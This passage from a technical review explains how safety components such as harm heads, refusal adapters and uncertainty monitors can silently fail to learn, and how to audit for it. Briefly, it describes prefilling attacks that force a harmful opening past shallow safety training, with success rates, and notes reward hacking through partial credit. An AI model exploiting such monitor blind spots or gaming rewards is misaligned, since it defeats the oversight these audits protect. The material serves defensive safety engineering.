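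| α = 1.5, W_out = 0 | 0.726 ± 0.012 | 5.7 | 0.904092 |
| α = 1.5, W_out random | 0.711 ± 0.031 | 7.4 | 0.903341 |

The results in the gradient column are solid and match the derivation, but the accuracy gap is much less certain. With two zeros, the three runs scored 0.277, 0.607 and 0.557, and Romanova and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a stable estimate of the effect. They also ran this ablation before they adopted a stricter check of the model's answers. In a separate comparison, the older check scored the prefix-only model too low but did not affect the score of the model with a working branch. A model with a stuck branch is effectively a prefix-only model, so part of the gap could come from the scoring.

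For detecting this failure, the spread across runs matters more than the average. The run with a recorded gradient of exactly zero scored 0.607, the best of the three, while always guessing the most common category scores 0.476 on the full validation set. A team with only that run would have seen that the model had learned something from training and could easily have credited the branch, even though all the learning happened in the prefix and the other trainable parts.

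Longer training would probably make the failure harder to notice. In the main experiments, which used a larger model and 6,000 steps, the prefix alone reached an accuracy of 0.739, and adding one working branch raised it to 0.778. A stuck branch there would presumably have left accuracy near 0.739, which looks respectable without the 0.778 for comparison.

A safety adapter is often trained alongside other components that can hide its failure to learn. If a team adds a gated refusal branch and fine-tunes other parts of the model on refusals in the same run, the model will refuse more harmful requests whether or not the branch works. *CLEAR* freezes the backbone and trains only the gate and the adapter, so a stuck adapter would be easier to spot. The gate's loss would still fall, but the attack success rate would stay at 32.3 percent.

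Khemais (2026) had already proved that the double zero is a fixed point. *Exact Network Surgery* describes how to enlarge a partly trained network by inserting a new block without changing the network's output at the moment of insertion. Setting either the block's gate or its output weights to zero achieves this, but Khemais warns against doing both.

Khemais ran the three options for 600 steps each, from the same starting model and with the same data. With a zero gate and a random branch, the gate moved at step 1 and the branch received its first gradient at step 2. With an open gate and zero output weights, the branch received a gradient at step 1. With both the gate and the output weights at zero, the gradients of the gate and the branch were exactly zero at all 600 steps. The three loss curves were nearly indistinguishable, since the rest of the network kept training. Khemais ran each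 option only once, but the exact zeros follow from a proof, so more runs would add little.

A small but nonzero gate is not evidence of the same failure. In the run that started with a zero gate and a random branch, the gate moved at the first step but ended at only 0.00027. In a later experiment, Khemais varied the branch's learning rate and recorded both the gate and the size of the branch's output. The run with the smallest final gate, 0.108, had the largest product of the two, 1.125, because its branch had grown 45-fold. A run with a gate of 0.644 had a product of only 0.204. An audit should therefore look for a gate that has stayed at exactly zero rather than rank branches by gate size.

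Romanova and colleagues found another failure in which the gradient is nonzero. In a different design, they fed the history into several layers through a set of slots, and the final projection started at zero. All the slots therefore began identical and received identical updates. After 600 steps, the largest difference between any two slots was exactly zero. Increasing the number of slots from 2 to 32 raised accuracy only from 0.641 to 0.645, because the extra slots were copies.

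Chen and colleagues prove more generally that two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical under gradient descent. A harm head with 64 hidden units that all start at the same constant would therefore have the capacity of one unit. It would pass the gradient-flow audit because every parameter gets a gradient and changes. Comparing the units' weights with one another would reveal the problem.

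### Inputs for which a model has no evidence

Some components receive zero gradient only on certain inputs. The clearest example comes from evidential models, classifiers designed to report when their answer is uncertain. This makes them attractive as monitors, since unfamiliar inputs often need human review.

Instead of applying a softmax, an evidential classifier turns each raw output oₖ into an amount of evidence eₖ for class k, which can't be negative. It then computes

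aₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ aₖ, pₖ = aₖ / S, u = K / S

where K is the number of classes, pₖ is the probability of class k, and u is the vacuity, a measure of how little the model knows. With no evidence for any class, every probability is 1/K and the vacuity is 1, its maximum.

The simplest way to keep evidence from going negative is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) shows that this stops the model from learning from any training example for which it has no evidence. Pandey and Yu call these examples the zero-evidence region.

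The derivation is short. One common loss is log S − log a_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to a raw output is

∂L/∂oₖ = (1/S − tₖ/aₖ) · (slope of eₖ at oₖ)

where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take a harm monitor with two classes, and a harmful text for which both raw outputs are negative. Both amounts of evidence are zero, so both values of a are 1 and S is 2. The first factor is 1/2 − 1 = −0.5 for "harmful" and 0.5 for "harmless", a clear push in the right direction. But the slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so both products are zero. The label has no effect on the model. Pandey and Yu prove the same for the two other losses in common use.

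An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of its usual loss is the predicted probability minus the target tₖ. An example with an undecided prediction therefore still produces a large gradient.

The failure affects the inputs a monitor most needs to learn from. A good evidential model should have no evidence for inputs that are new, difficult or unlike its training data. Engineers want this at deployment, because the resulting high vacuity can trigger a review. During training, however, the model may learn nothing from the first labelled examples of a new kind of attack because they are new.

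Such an input can still leave the region by chance, because all inputs share the model's weights and an update from one example shifts the raw outputs for others. The monitor as a whole is stuck only if every training example lies in the region. An audit on a mixed batch can miss the problem because the familiar examples supply a gradient. It's better to run the audit on the unfamiliar examples alone and to count how many training examples have almost no evidence.

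Pandey and Yu demonstrated the effect with four images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network learned all four within a few steps. The evidential version got two right, had zero evidence for the other two, and stayed at 50 percent accuracy. Testing whether a model can overfit a small batch rarely exposes a disconnected component, but it does expose this failure.

The usual regularizer makes the problem worse. It is an extra loss term that penalizes evidence for the wrong classes, to stop the model being confidently wrong. It doesn't raise evidence for the right class, so it can't move an example out of the zero-evidence region, and it tends to push other examples towards it. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using ReLU and a regularizer strength of 1.0, all 50,000 training images ended with average evidence of 0.01 or less.

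To fix this, they compute evidence with the exponential function, which is never exactly zero, and add a loss term, −u·log e_y, with u treated as a constant. When e_y = exp(o_y), the gradient of this term with respect to o_y is −u. It is strongest, at −1, where the model has no evidence, and weakens as evidence grows.

The results suggest that the choice of function accounts for much of the gain in accuracy when the rest of the set-up is good. With the loss given above, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.3 percent with ReLU, 76.1 percent with the exponential, and 76.4 percent with the exponential and the new term. With a weaker loss based on squared error, the exponential alone reached only 43.0 percent, and adding the new term raised this to 75.7 percent. The exponential alone also left many examples in the low-evidence range. In the same count on CIFAR-100, 48,318 images were at or below 0.01,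 compared with 30 when the new term was added.

Pandey and Yu's full method also improved detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is closer to a monitor's purpose. They tested whether vacuity could separate CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUC was 0.743 with ReLU and 0.883 with their full method, compared with 0.867 for an ordinary classifier's confidence score.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extends the remedy and qualifies the claim. Only ReLU gives a gradient of exactly zero over a whole range of raw outputs. With the exponential or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), the gradient becomes extremely small. At a raw output of −10, both have a slope of about 0.000045, so the model isn't strictly stuck, but the signal is too weak to be useful.

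Their new term, −u·o_y, applies only while the raw output o_y is negative. Its gradient reaches the raw output without passing through the evidence function, so the term works even with ReLU. They also propose a function that is exponential for negative raw outputs and linear for positive ones, which avoids the exponential's rapid growth. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, ReLU reached 33.1 percent. The smoother functions reached about 90 percent without the new term and about half a percentage point more with it.

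In one of their experiments, the older kind of model, trained with a strong regularizer, had a calibration error of only 1.6 percent, but its accuracy had collapsed to 34.3 percent and its predictions were nearly uniform on many test images. The improved model kept an accuracy of about 70 percent but had a calibration error of 26.4 percent because its confidence was far too low. A team that judged an uncertainty monitor by calibration alone would have picked the collapsed model. The derivation applies unchanged to a harm monitor on a language model, but these experiments all use image models, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to what would happen there.

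### Hard thresholds and saturated sigmoids

A hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Suppose the gate in the running example outputs 1 when the head's score s exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If s is 0.70, raising it to 0.71 leaves the output at 0, so the gradient that passes back through the gate is zero. The same is true at 0.95. A head trained only on the quality of the final reply, which comes after the gate, would receive no gradient from the first step and could not learn.

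The audit's result depends on how the programmer writes the threshold. In PyTorch, a comparison such as `s > 0.8` cuts the training graph, so the head's parameters show no gradient. Rounding the score with `torch.round` keeps the graph intact and returns a gradient of zero. Neither is a problem if the head has its own loss computed before the threshold, as in the running example and in SafeRI. Engineers who need a gradient through the gate usually replace the threshold with a sigmoid during training, or keep the threshold and use a smooth function's slope in the backward pass.

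The sigmoid σ(z) has its own flat regions. Its slope is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which falls quickly as z moves away from zero:

| z | σ(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The slope of σ(z) is never zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it zero on a computer. In standard 32-bit precision, σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 17, and the computed slope is then exactly zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training large models, this happens at about z = 6.3, so a gate can be stuck open even when z is only moderately large.

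Whether saturation matters depends on the loss. Suppose the harm head gives a harmless text z = 10, a confident mistake. With squared error, the gradient is 2·(σ − 0)·σ·(1 − σ), or about 0.00009. With cross-entropy computed directly from z, the sigmoid's slope, σ·(1 − σ), cancels and the gradient is σ − 0, or almost 1. The running example uses cross-entropy, so the head can recover from such mistakes. If a sigmoid gate that scales an adapter learns only from the adapter's effect on the output, the slope does not cancel and the gate can get stuck. This is another reason to give the gate its own loss, as *CLEAR* does.

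### Healthy layers that start at zero

A gradient of zero at the first step is often a sign of good practice. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026), which adds new kinds of input to a frozen model, starts the last matrix of each adapter at zero so that the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original. Standard LoRA similarly starts its matrix B at zero, which makes the gradient of its other matrix, A, zero at the first step because that gradient has B as a factor. An audit that checks only the first step will therefore report a zero gradient for A in every healthy standard LoRA adapter.

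The way to tell these cases apart is to repeat the audit after a few steps. The derivation above predicts which parameters have a gradient:

| Starting values | At step 1 | At step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate zero, branch random | Gate | Gate and branch |
| Gate open, output weights zero | Output weights | Gate and whole branch |
| Both zero | None | None |

A single step can raise suspicion if nothing in the component has a gradient, but a later check is needed to confirm that a zero has gone away. Two steps are enough in theory, but in practice it's safer to wait for ten or twenty. Many training schedules begin with a learning rate of zero and raise it gradually, so the first step may change nothing. Training in 16-bit precision also often skips the first few updates while the software finds a suitable scale for the gradients. The audit should count only steps at which the optimizer changed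 the parameters.

If the zero persists, the component may be stuck, or the batch may never have opened its gate. For a branch with a learned gate, these cases can be separated by setting α to a small value such as 0.01 on a copy of the model and running one backward pass. If W_out now receives a gradient, the path was intact and the gradient was zero because α and W_out were both zero. Starting α at that small value, or W_out at random values, also fixes the problem.

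If W_out still receives no gradient, one possible cause is checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate values during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* points out that if a gate is open in the forward pass but closed by the time of the recomputation, the adapters drop out of the graph. The gradients are then wrong, and some implementations raise no error. The code has to keep the gate open until the backward pass has finished.

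## Components whose learning signal is too weak

A component can have a nonzero gradient and still learn almost nothing. A test for nonzero gradients passes both 0.000001 and 1. One check in torchtest2 compares each gradient's size with its parameter's size, but Gwardys built it to flag gradients that are too large. Checking whether parameters change is no stricter, because Adam's first step moves a parameter by about the learning rate whether its gradient is 1 or 0.000001.

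*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) showed that a module can be connected to the loss and still fail to learn. Glasmachers took a network design that reads handwritten digits with about 99.3 percent accuracy, stacked small modules on top that only had to pass the answer through unchanged, and trained everything together from one loss. With one extra module, accuracy stayed near 99 percent. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With four, no run learned, and the weights stayed very close to their starting values. Glasmachers's explanation is that no module gets a useful learning signal until the others work reasonably well. A harm head with its own loss is much less likely to have this problem, but several ordinary training settings can still weaken its signal.

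### A small loss weight

Under plain gradient descent, a small weight λ on the safety loss slows the head's learning. Each step changes w by the learning rate times λ times the gradient of L_safety, so the head learns ten times more slowly with λ = 0.1 than with λ = 1. Some monitoring heads are trained with much smaller values. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) tried weights of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 for tiny heads that estimate when a model on a microcontroller is likely to be wrong.

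With Adam the brake mostly disappears. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and computes

step = learning rate · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001. Multiplying the loss by λ multiplies both m and √v by λ, so λ cancels. Suppose a weight in the head has a steady gradient of 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.001. With λ = 1 the step is 0.001 × 0.02/0.02 = 0.001. With λ = 0.001 it is 0.001 × 0.00002/0.00002, which is again 0.001. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point about training with a separate Adam optimizer for each task: scaling the gradients is ineffective, so its experiments scale the learning rates instead.

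The cancellation fails in the shared layers, because there Adam receives only the sum of the two gradients. If a backbone weight has a gradient of 0.5 from the main task and −0.5 from the safety loss, the sum is 0.45 with λ = 0.1 and −0.5 with λ = 2. Adam moves the weight about equally far either way, but in opposite directions. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) derive this partial invariance in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* and suggest it as one reason why Adam does well when several tasks share a backbone. In their tests on street scenes, where a network labelled objects and estimated depth, every Pareto-optimal run (one that no other run beat on all measures) used Adam rather than gradient descent with momentum.

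Under Adam, a harm head with a small safety-loss weight λ still learns at nearly full speed, but from features that the safety loss has done little to shape. If the head learns slowly, raising its learning rate should help more than raising λ. Raising λ may help if the backbone's activations lack information the head needs, but λ has little effect when the backbone is frozen.

Weight decay can stop Adam from compensating for a small gradient. The original form of Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then normalizes the sum. For a weight of 0.5 and a decay setting of 0.01, the decay term is 0.005, which is 250 times the scaled gradient of 0.00002 in the example above. The optimizer would then mostly shrink the head's weights towards zero. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately.

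### Conflict with the main task

In shared layers, the gradients of the two losses can also conflict. Suppose two backbone weights have a main-task gradient of (3, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). With λ = 0.1 the combined gradient is (2.9, 0.1), and a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the main loss but raises the safety loss. Changes to these two weights would lower the safety loss only if λ were above 1.5. The head keeps adapting to the changing backbone, so L_safety may still fall, but by less than it could.

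Opposed gradient directions are not necessarily a sign of trouble, since Elich and colleagues also found them between examples of a single task, sometimes more strongly than between tasks. Gradient size was what distinguished the tasks. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) likewise describes differences in loss scale as a well-known reason that one task can dominate. Both works study images, and neither includes a safety loss. Still, a next-token loss that covers every token and a harm loss that covers one label per text could easily differ in scale.

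Detaching the hidden state before it reaches the head prevents conflict between classification and monitoring, which Lamaakal and colleagues call a "tug-of-war". They offer this as an option for small datasets and sensitive backbones. The safety loss then can't shape the backbone's features, just as with a frozen backbone.

### Clipping by the global norm

Most training code clips gradients by their combined norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If this norm exceeds a limit c, the code multiplies every gradient by c divided by the norm. Suppose c is 1, the backbone's gradient has a norm of 10 and the head's has a norm of 0.05. Clipping shrinks both about tenfold, so the head's norm falls to 0.005, even though the backbone's gradient alone caused the clipping.

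Li, Wu and Chang (2026) call this spill-over in *AGGC*. Their remedy groups parameters by type and keeps each group's gradient within a range based on its recent history. On a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 72.93 percent with the method and 69.5 percent with ordinary LoRA. This is only weak evidence about spill-over, because the method also enlarges unusually small gradients.

The effect of clipping is probably minor in a healthy run. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of one language model's training, reports that clipping at 1.0 took effect on only 0.16 percent of steps after the warm-up period, and that these steps were always isolated. Adam also cancels any clipping factor that stays constant from step to step. Clipping does more harm to a head if it happens on the batches that matter most for training that head.

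*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this problem. A language model stores a vector for every token it can read. If a token never appears in pretraining, weight decay can shrink its vector almost to zero. In models such as Mamba, which carry context forward through gated memory, processing such a token later can produce a gradient more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than normal. Computing the gradient's norm requires squaring each entry, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. The code then divides the gradients by this infinite norm, which sets every gradient in the model to exactly zero for that batch.

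The failure raises no error, and a check for changed parameters passes because momentum and weight decay keep changing the backbone. When Liu and colleagues continued training one 4-billion-parameter model on Telugu text, the failure wiped out the gradient on about 20 percent of steps. In their survey, 20 of 38 gated and hybrid models that store input and output vectors separately had usable near-zero tokens. These tokens include fragments of less common languages and markers from chat templates. A harm head trained jointly with such a model would lose its signal on texts that contain them. Three lines of code fix the problem by clipping the input vectors separately from everything else and computing their norm in a way that can't overflow.

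### Updates lost to rounding

A component can receive a good gradient and lose the update when the computer stores the result. Bfloat16 has few digits to spare. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the gap between neighbouring values near a weight w as

gap = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Ordinary rounding discards any step smaller than half the gap.

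For a weight of 0.6, log₂ 0.6 is about −0.74, which rounds down to −1, so the gap is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039. The closest available value to 0.6 is 0.6015625. Subtracting 0.001 gives 0.6005625, which rounds back to 0.6015625, so the weight doesn't change. Six hundred identical steps would also leave it unchanged, although together they should have brought it to about zero. In float32 the gap at 0.6 is about 0.00000006, so a single step moves the weight to 0.599.

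This failure can begin after a component passes an early audit. PyTorch starts a linear head on a 4,096-number hidden state with weights no larger than about 0.016. In bfloat16, a step of 0.0001 can change weights of that size but not weights above about 0.03. The head would therefore learn at first, and then its weights would freeze one by one as they grew. With the same step size, a gate that starts at 1.5 would never change.

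*Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) shows that this rounding of weight updates limits training even with a carefully tuned learning rate, while rounding in the forward and backward passes matters much less. The usual solution is to keep a float32 master copy of the weights. Another is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. If adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.0039 apart, an increase of 0.001 would then round up about 26 percent of the time.

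A master copy protects training but doesn't guarantee that the model in use has changed. In reinforcement learning, the trainer often keeps float32 weights while a separate program generates text from a bfloat16 copy. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a common learning rate, Gao and Gao found that only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the weights in that copy changed per step. In one test on 64 logic puzzles, a single step raised the accuracy of a float32 copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bfloat16 copy had reached only 0.19 after three steps. Stochastic rounding, combined with computing the loss on the copy in use, improved final accuracy by an average of 6.1 points across 25 matched pairs of runs. Stochastic rounding alone made some runs collapse. None of these tasks concerned safety, but the results suggest that an audit should compare the weights that will actually run, in the format in which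 they will run.

### Batches in which every sample gets the same reward

Reinforcement learning can lose its signal even when the network, the optimizer and the number format all work. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how this happens in GRPO, a popular method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

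advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If all the answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing. (The code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a refusal adapter receives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and each prompt has a group of eight independent answers. If half of all answers are safe, fewer than 1 percent of groups are unanimous. This rises to 43 percent when 90 percent of answers are safe, and to 92 percent when 99 percent are safe. The percentages are the same when 90 or 99 percent of answers are unsafe. Learning is therefore slowest when the adapter almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

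A gradient check can easily miss this because many runs add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and that penalty supplies a gradient even when the reward supplies none. Verma recommends logging the fraction of unanimous groups and, separately, how many were all right and how many all wrong. A model can still learn when this fraction is high. In one of Verma's runs, on hard mathematics problems, 70 percent of steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma decided to stop the run, then found that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

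Safety training often adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward, which can hide the problem further. If all eight answers are equally safe but differ in helpfulness, the total reward varies and the group doesn't count as unanimous. The safety reward still adds nothing to the comparison, so its variation is worth logging separately.

Giving partial credit for near misses makes the scores within a group more likely to differ, but, as Verma warns, it also gives the model more ways to raise its score without doing the task. Resampling until the scores in a group differ avoids that risk but takes more computation.

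### Safety training that fades after the first tokens

The learning signal can also be uneven within a single response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. A model that has learned to open with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who forces a different opening can often get the harmful answer. This failure is in the backbone's learned behaviour rather than in a separate component.

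*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) measures the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the next-token probabilities of the original model and its safety-trained version. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 at later positions.

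They attribute this to the gradient. Early tokens influence everything that follows, so parameters that affect them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, while later tokens receive a weaker signal. The argument is plausible, but the paper's main evidence is the change in output probabilities, not gradients measured at each position. The two versions of the model also differ in all their later training, not only the safety training.

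*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Once a response has begun "Sorry, I cannot", even the original model can predict much of the rest of the refusal, and training on tokens the model already expects produces little gradient. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove this for the case where the model is nearly certain of each later token. Their measurements on two Llama models support a milder version. Token probabilities rise sharply after the opening and settle around 0.5, which they describe as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, though, the gradient on the correct token's raw score is still half its maximum, so this effect alone probably doesn't eliminate the training signal at later positions.

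Later positions can learn more when training targets them. Bach and colleagues penalized tokens that the original model still favoured in harmful contexts, and trained the model to imitate an exaggerated version of its own safety training. The success rate of attacks that force a harmful opening fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, with little change in general ability, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the method changes the training objective as well as where it applies, the improvement doesn't show that weak gradients caused the original vulnerability.

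Some components, such as SafeRI's adapter, switch on partway through a reply. If the adapter's training examples all begin with a refusal, it may be weakest later in the reply, where it is needed. Averaging the loss over a whole response would hide this weakness, so it is better to plot the loss by token position and test the adapter on replies that have already become unsafe.

### Measuring a weak signal

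The simplest measure is the gradient per parameter. A component's gradient norm grows with its size, so one divides the norm by the square root of the number of parameters. Romanova and colleagues did this for their personalization models, comparing the encoder that compresses a user's history with the module that passes the result into the backbone:

| Design | Encoder | Passing module | Ratio | Accuracy |
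|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 2-layer encoder | 0.00182 | 0.00928 | 0.196 | 0.739 |
| Prefix, 16-layer encoder | 0.00054 | 0.0135 | 0.040 | 0.669 |
| Prefix and one gated branch | 0.00103 | 0.00175 | 0.589 | 0.778 |

Romanova and colleagues warn that the figures don't show that the passing module in the second design absorbed the signal the encoder needed. The figures come from one random seed on one task, and they fit other explanations equally well. The ratio can also mislead, because it is about fifteen times higher in the third design than in the second, while the encoder's own gradient is only 1.9 times higher. Most of the difference comes from the passing module's smaller gradient. Since Adam rescales gradients, a small gradient doesn't by itself mean that a component's parameters change slowly.

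The ratio of update size to weight size better reflects how much the weights actually change. It is the norm of a step divided by the norm of the weights it changes, with both measured after clipping, optimizer scaling and rounding. A head that starts near zero will have a large ratio at first, and steps that keep reversing direction can produce a normal ratio with little net change in the weights. Measuring the total distance from the starting weights after a few hundred steps catches the second problem.

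For a shared backbone, the useful figure is each loss's share of the gradient, which takes a separate backward pass per loss to compute. If the main task's gradient has a norm of 2.0, the safety gradient has a norm of 0.5 and the safety loss's weight λ is 0.1, then the safety loss supplies 0.05 out of 2.05, or about 2.4 percent. The angle between the two gradients shows whether they conflict. But a larger share doesn't guarantee faster learning. Li and colleagues cite evidence in the AGGC paper from reinforcement learning that gradients from different tasks can differ in size by up to 15 to 33 times, and that size is an unreliable guide to progress.

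Some limits follow from arithmetic, including half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values and the overflow at 1.84 × 10¹⁹. Most of the other numbers are conventions, such as clipping at a norm of 1.0 or setting λ to 0.1, and no theory supports those particular values. Many practitioners also use the rule of thumb that updates should be about a thousandth of the weights' size, but in pure bfloat16 a step of a thousandth of a weight's size would round away. There is no established minimum for gradient per parameter or for a safety loss's share, and no agreed maximum for the fraction of unanimous groups.

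A comparison run gives a better reference than any of these numbers. An engineer can freeze a copy of the backbone, train only the head on the same labelled texts, and score this head and the jointly trained one on new examples. If the head does well when trained alone but poorly in the joint run, joint training is probably the cause. If it does poorly in both, the problem may be the labels or the backbone's features, and a stronger gradient is unlikely to help.

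## Counting dead units inside a component

A component can pass the gradient-flow audit while most of it does nothing. Suppose we add a hidden layer of 64 units to the harm head in the running example, between the backbone's state and the score, and 40 of those units output zero on every input. The layer's weight matrix still has a nonzero gradient because of the other 24. The audit treats the matrix as one parameter, so the layer passes. To find the 40 dead units, we have to check each unit separately.

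### How a ReLU unit dies

Each hidden unit computes z = w·x + b from its input x and outputs h = max(0, z), which is the ReLU function. For a single example, the gradient for its incoming weights is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0) · x

If z is negative on every input, the middle factor is always zero, so w and b never get a gradient. Neither do the unit's outgoing weights, because their gradient has h as a factor, which is also zero.

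A single oversized training step can leave a unit dead. Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of 0.5. An oversized step on an example whose inputs are near zero changes the bias a lot but barely changes the weights. If the bias falls to −3, then z is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the unit is dead.

A dead unit can recover only if something else changes. In joint training, the backbone may shift the unit's input x enough to switch it on again, but a frozen backbone leaves x unchanged. Weight decay rarely helps, because shrinking w and b in the same proportion doesn't change the sign of z. A leaky ReLU avoids the problem because its small slope for negative z preserves a weak gradient.

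### The dormancy score

The usual measure comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a unit's mean absolute activation by the average of that figure over its layer:

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| / (layer average of mean|h|)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four units have mean activations of 2.0, 1.0, 0.99 and 0.01. The layer average is 4.00 / 4 = 1.00, so the scores are also 2.0, 1.0, 0.99 and 0.01. Sokar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1. No unit is dormant at τ = 0, and only the last unit is dormant at the other two thresholds.

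The score is relative to the layer's average activation, so it can miss a layer in which every unit is barely active. If all four units have a mean activation of 0.000001, every score is 1 and no unit counts as dormant, although the layer passes on almost nothing. The score can also label active units as dormant. With mean activations of 100, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the last three units score about 0.035 and count as dormant at τ = 0.1 only because the first is so large. It's therefore worth logging the layer's average activation alongside the scores.

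In agents learning to play Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them didn't affect the agents' scores. Training targets that keep changing seem to be a major cause. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell if the labels were fixed and rose if they were repeatedly reshuffled. A harm head trained once on fixed labels is therefore probably at less risk than one that a team keeps retraining as its definition of harm changes. An agent's network with many dormant units was also worse than a fresh network at fitting a new target, which is a reason to consider retraining a harm head from scratch if many of its units are dormant.

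Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The output barely changes and the unit can start learning again, as with a gated branch that has only one factor at zero. Across 17 games, ReDo did better than weight decay or resetting a whole layer. Recycling randomly chosen units made performance collapse, so the method depends heavily on the score identifying the right units.

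### Measuring gradients instead of activations

A unit's activation can be a poor guide to whether it can still learn. A tanh unit that outputs 0.999 on every input passes back almost no gradient, like a saturated sigmoid, although its large activation makes it look healthy. A tanh unit with an output near zero has a slope near 1, so it passes back nearly all the gradient it receives even though it looks dormant.

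Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the activation in the dormancy score with the size of the unit's gradient. They call the new score GraMa. They argue that activations also mislead in networks that merge several branches or normalize their layers, as most modern backbones do. In one such network, which controls simulated bodies, they reset low-scoring units every 1,000 steps. Performance relative to the same agent without resets, over three runs, was:

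| Task | Resets by gradient | Resets by activation (ReDo) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.17 ± 0.07 |
| Humanoid, running | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Dog, standing | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.12 |
| Dog, walking | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |

The gradient score did better on all four tasks, though with only three runs, and the first gap is within the noise. With a different agent on a running task, gradient-based resets raised the return from 649 ± 182 to 706 ± 127, which is weak evidence of a gain. The two scores worked about equally well on a plain ReLU network. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 units that had low gradient scores early in training, and none rose above the threshold later.

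GraMa's formula uses the gradient at a unit's output, but the paper's proof that a silent unit scores zero relies on the ReLU's slope. The gradient at a dead ReLU unit's output is usually not zero, because changing that output would change the loss. It becomes zero only after passing back through the ReLU, so it is safer to measure the gradient before the ReLU or on the incoming weights. Like the older score, GraMa also divides by the layer average, so it detects no inactive units in a layer whose gradients are all equally tiny.

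### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The best counts of dead units come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to interpret a backbone's activity. An SAE rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but warns against reading too much into their existence. A team that raises an alarm whenever such a feature fires is using it as a monitor.

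Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed silent over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features grew quickly with the size of the dictionary:

| Features | Dead | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Other researchers use a different threshold. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) typically counts features as dead if they fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests the same rate but advises adapting it to the setting. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is dead by that rule, but Templeton's team would count it as live because it would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens. Even 10 million tokens can be too few to tell whether a feature is dead. If firings are independent, a feature that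 fires on one token in 10 million has a 37 percent chance of never firing in that sample. Many "dead" features in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on synthetic data, still fired occasionally.

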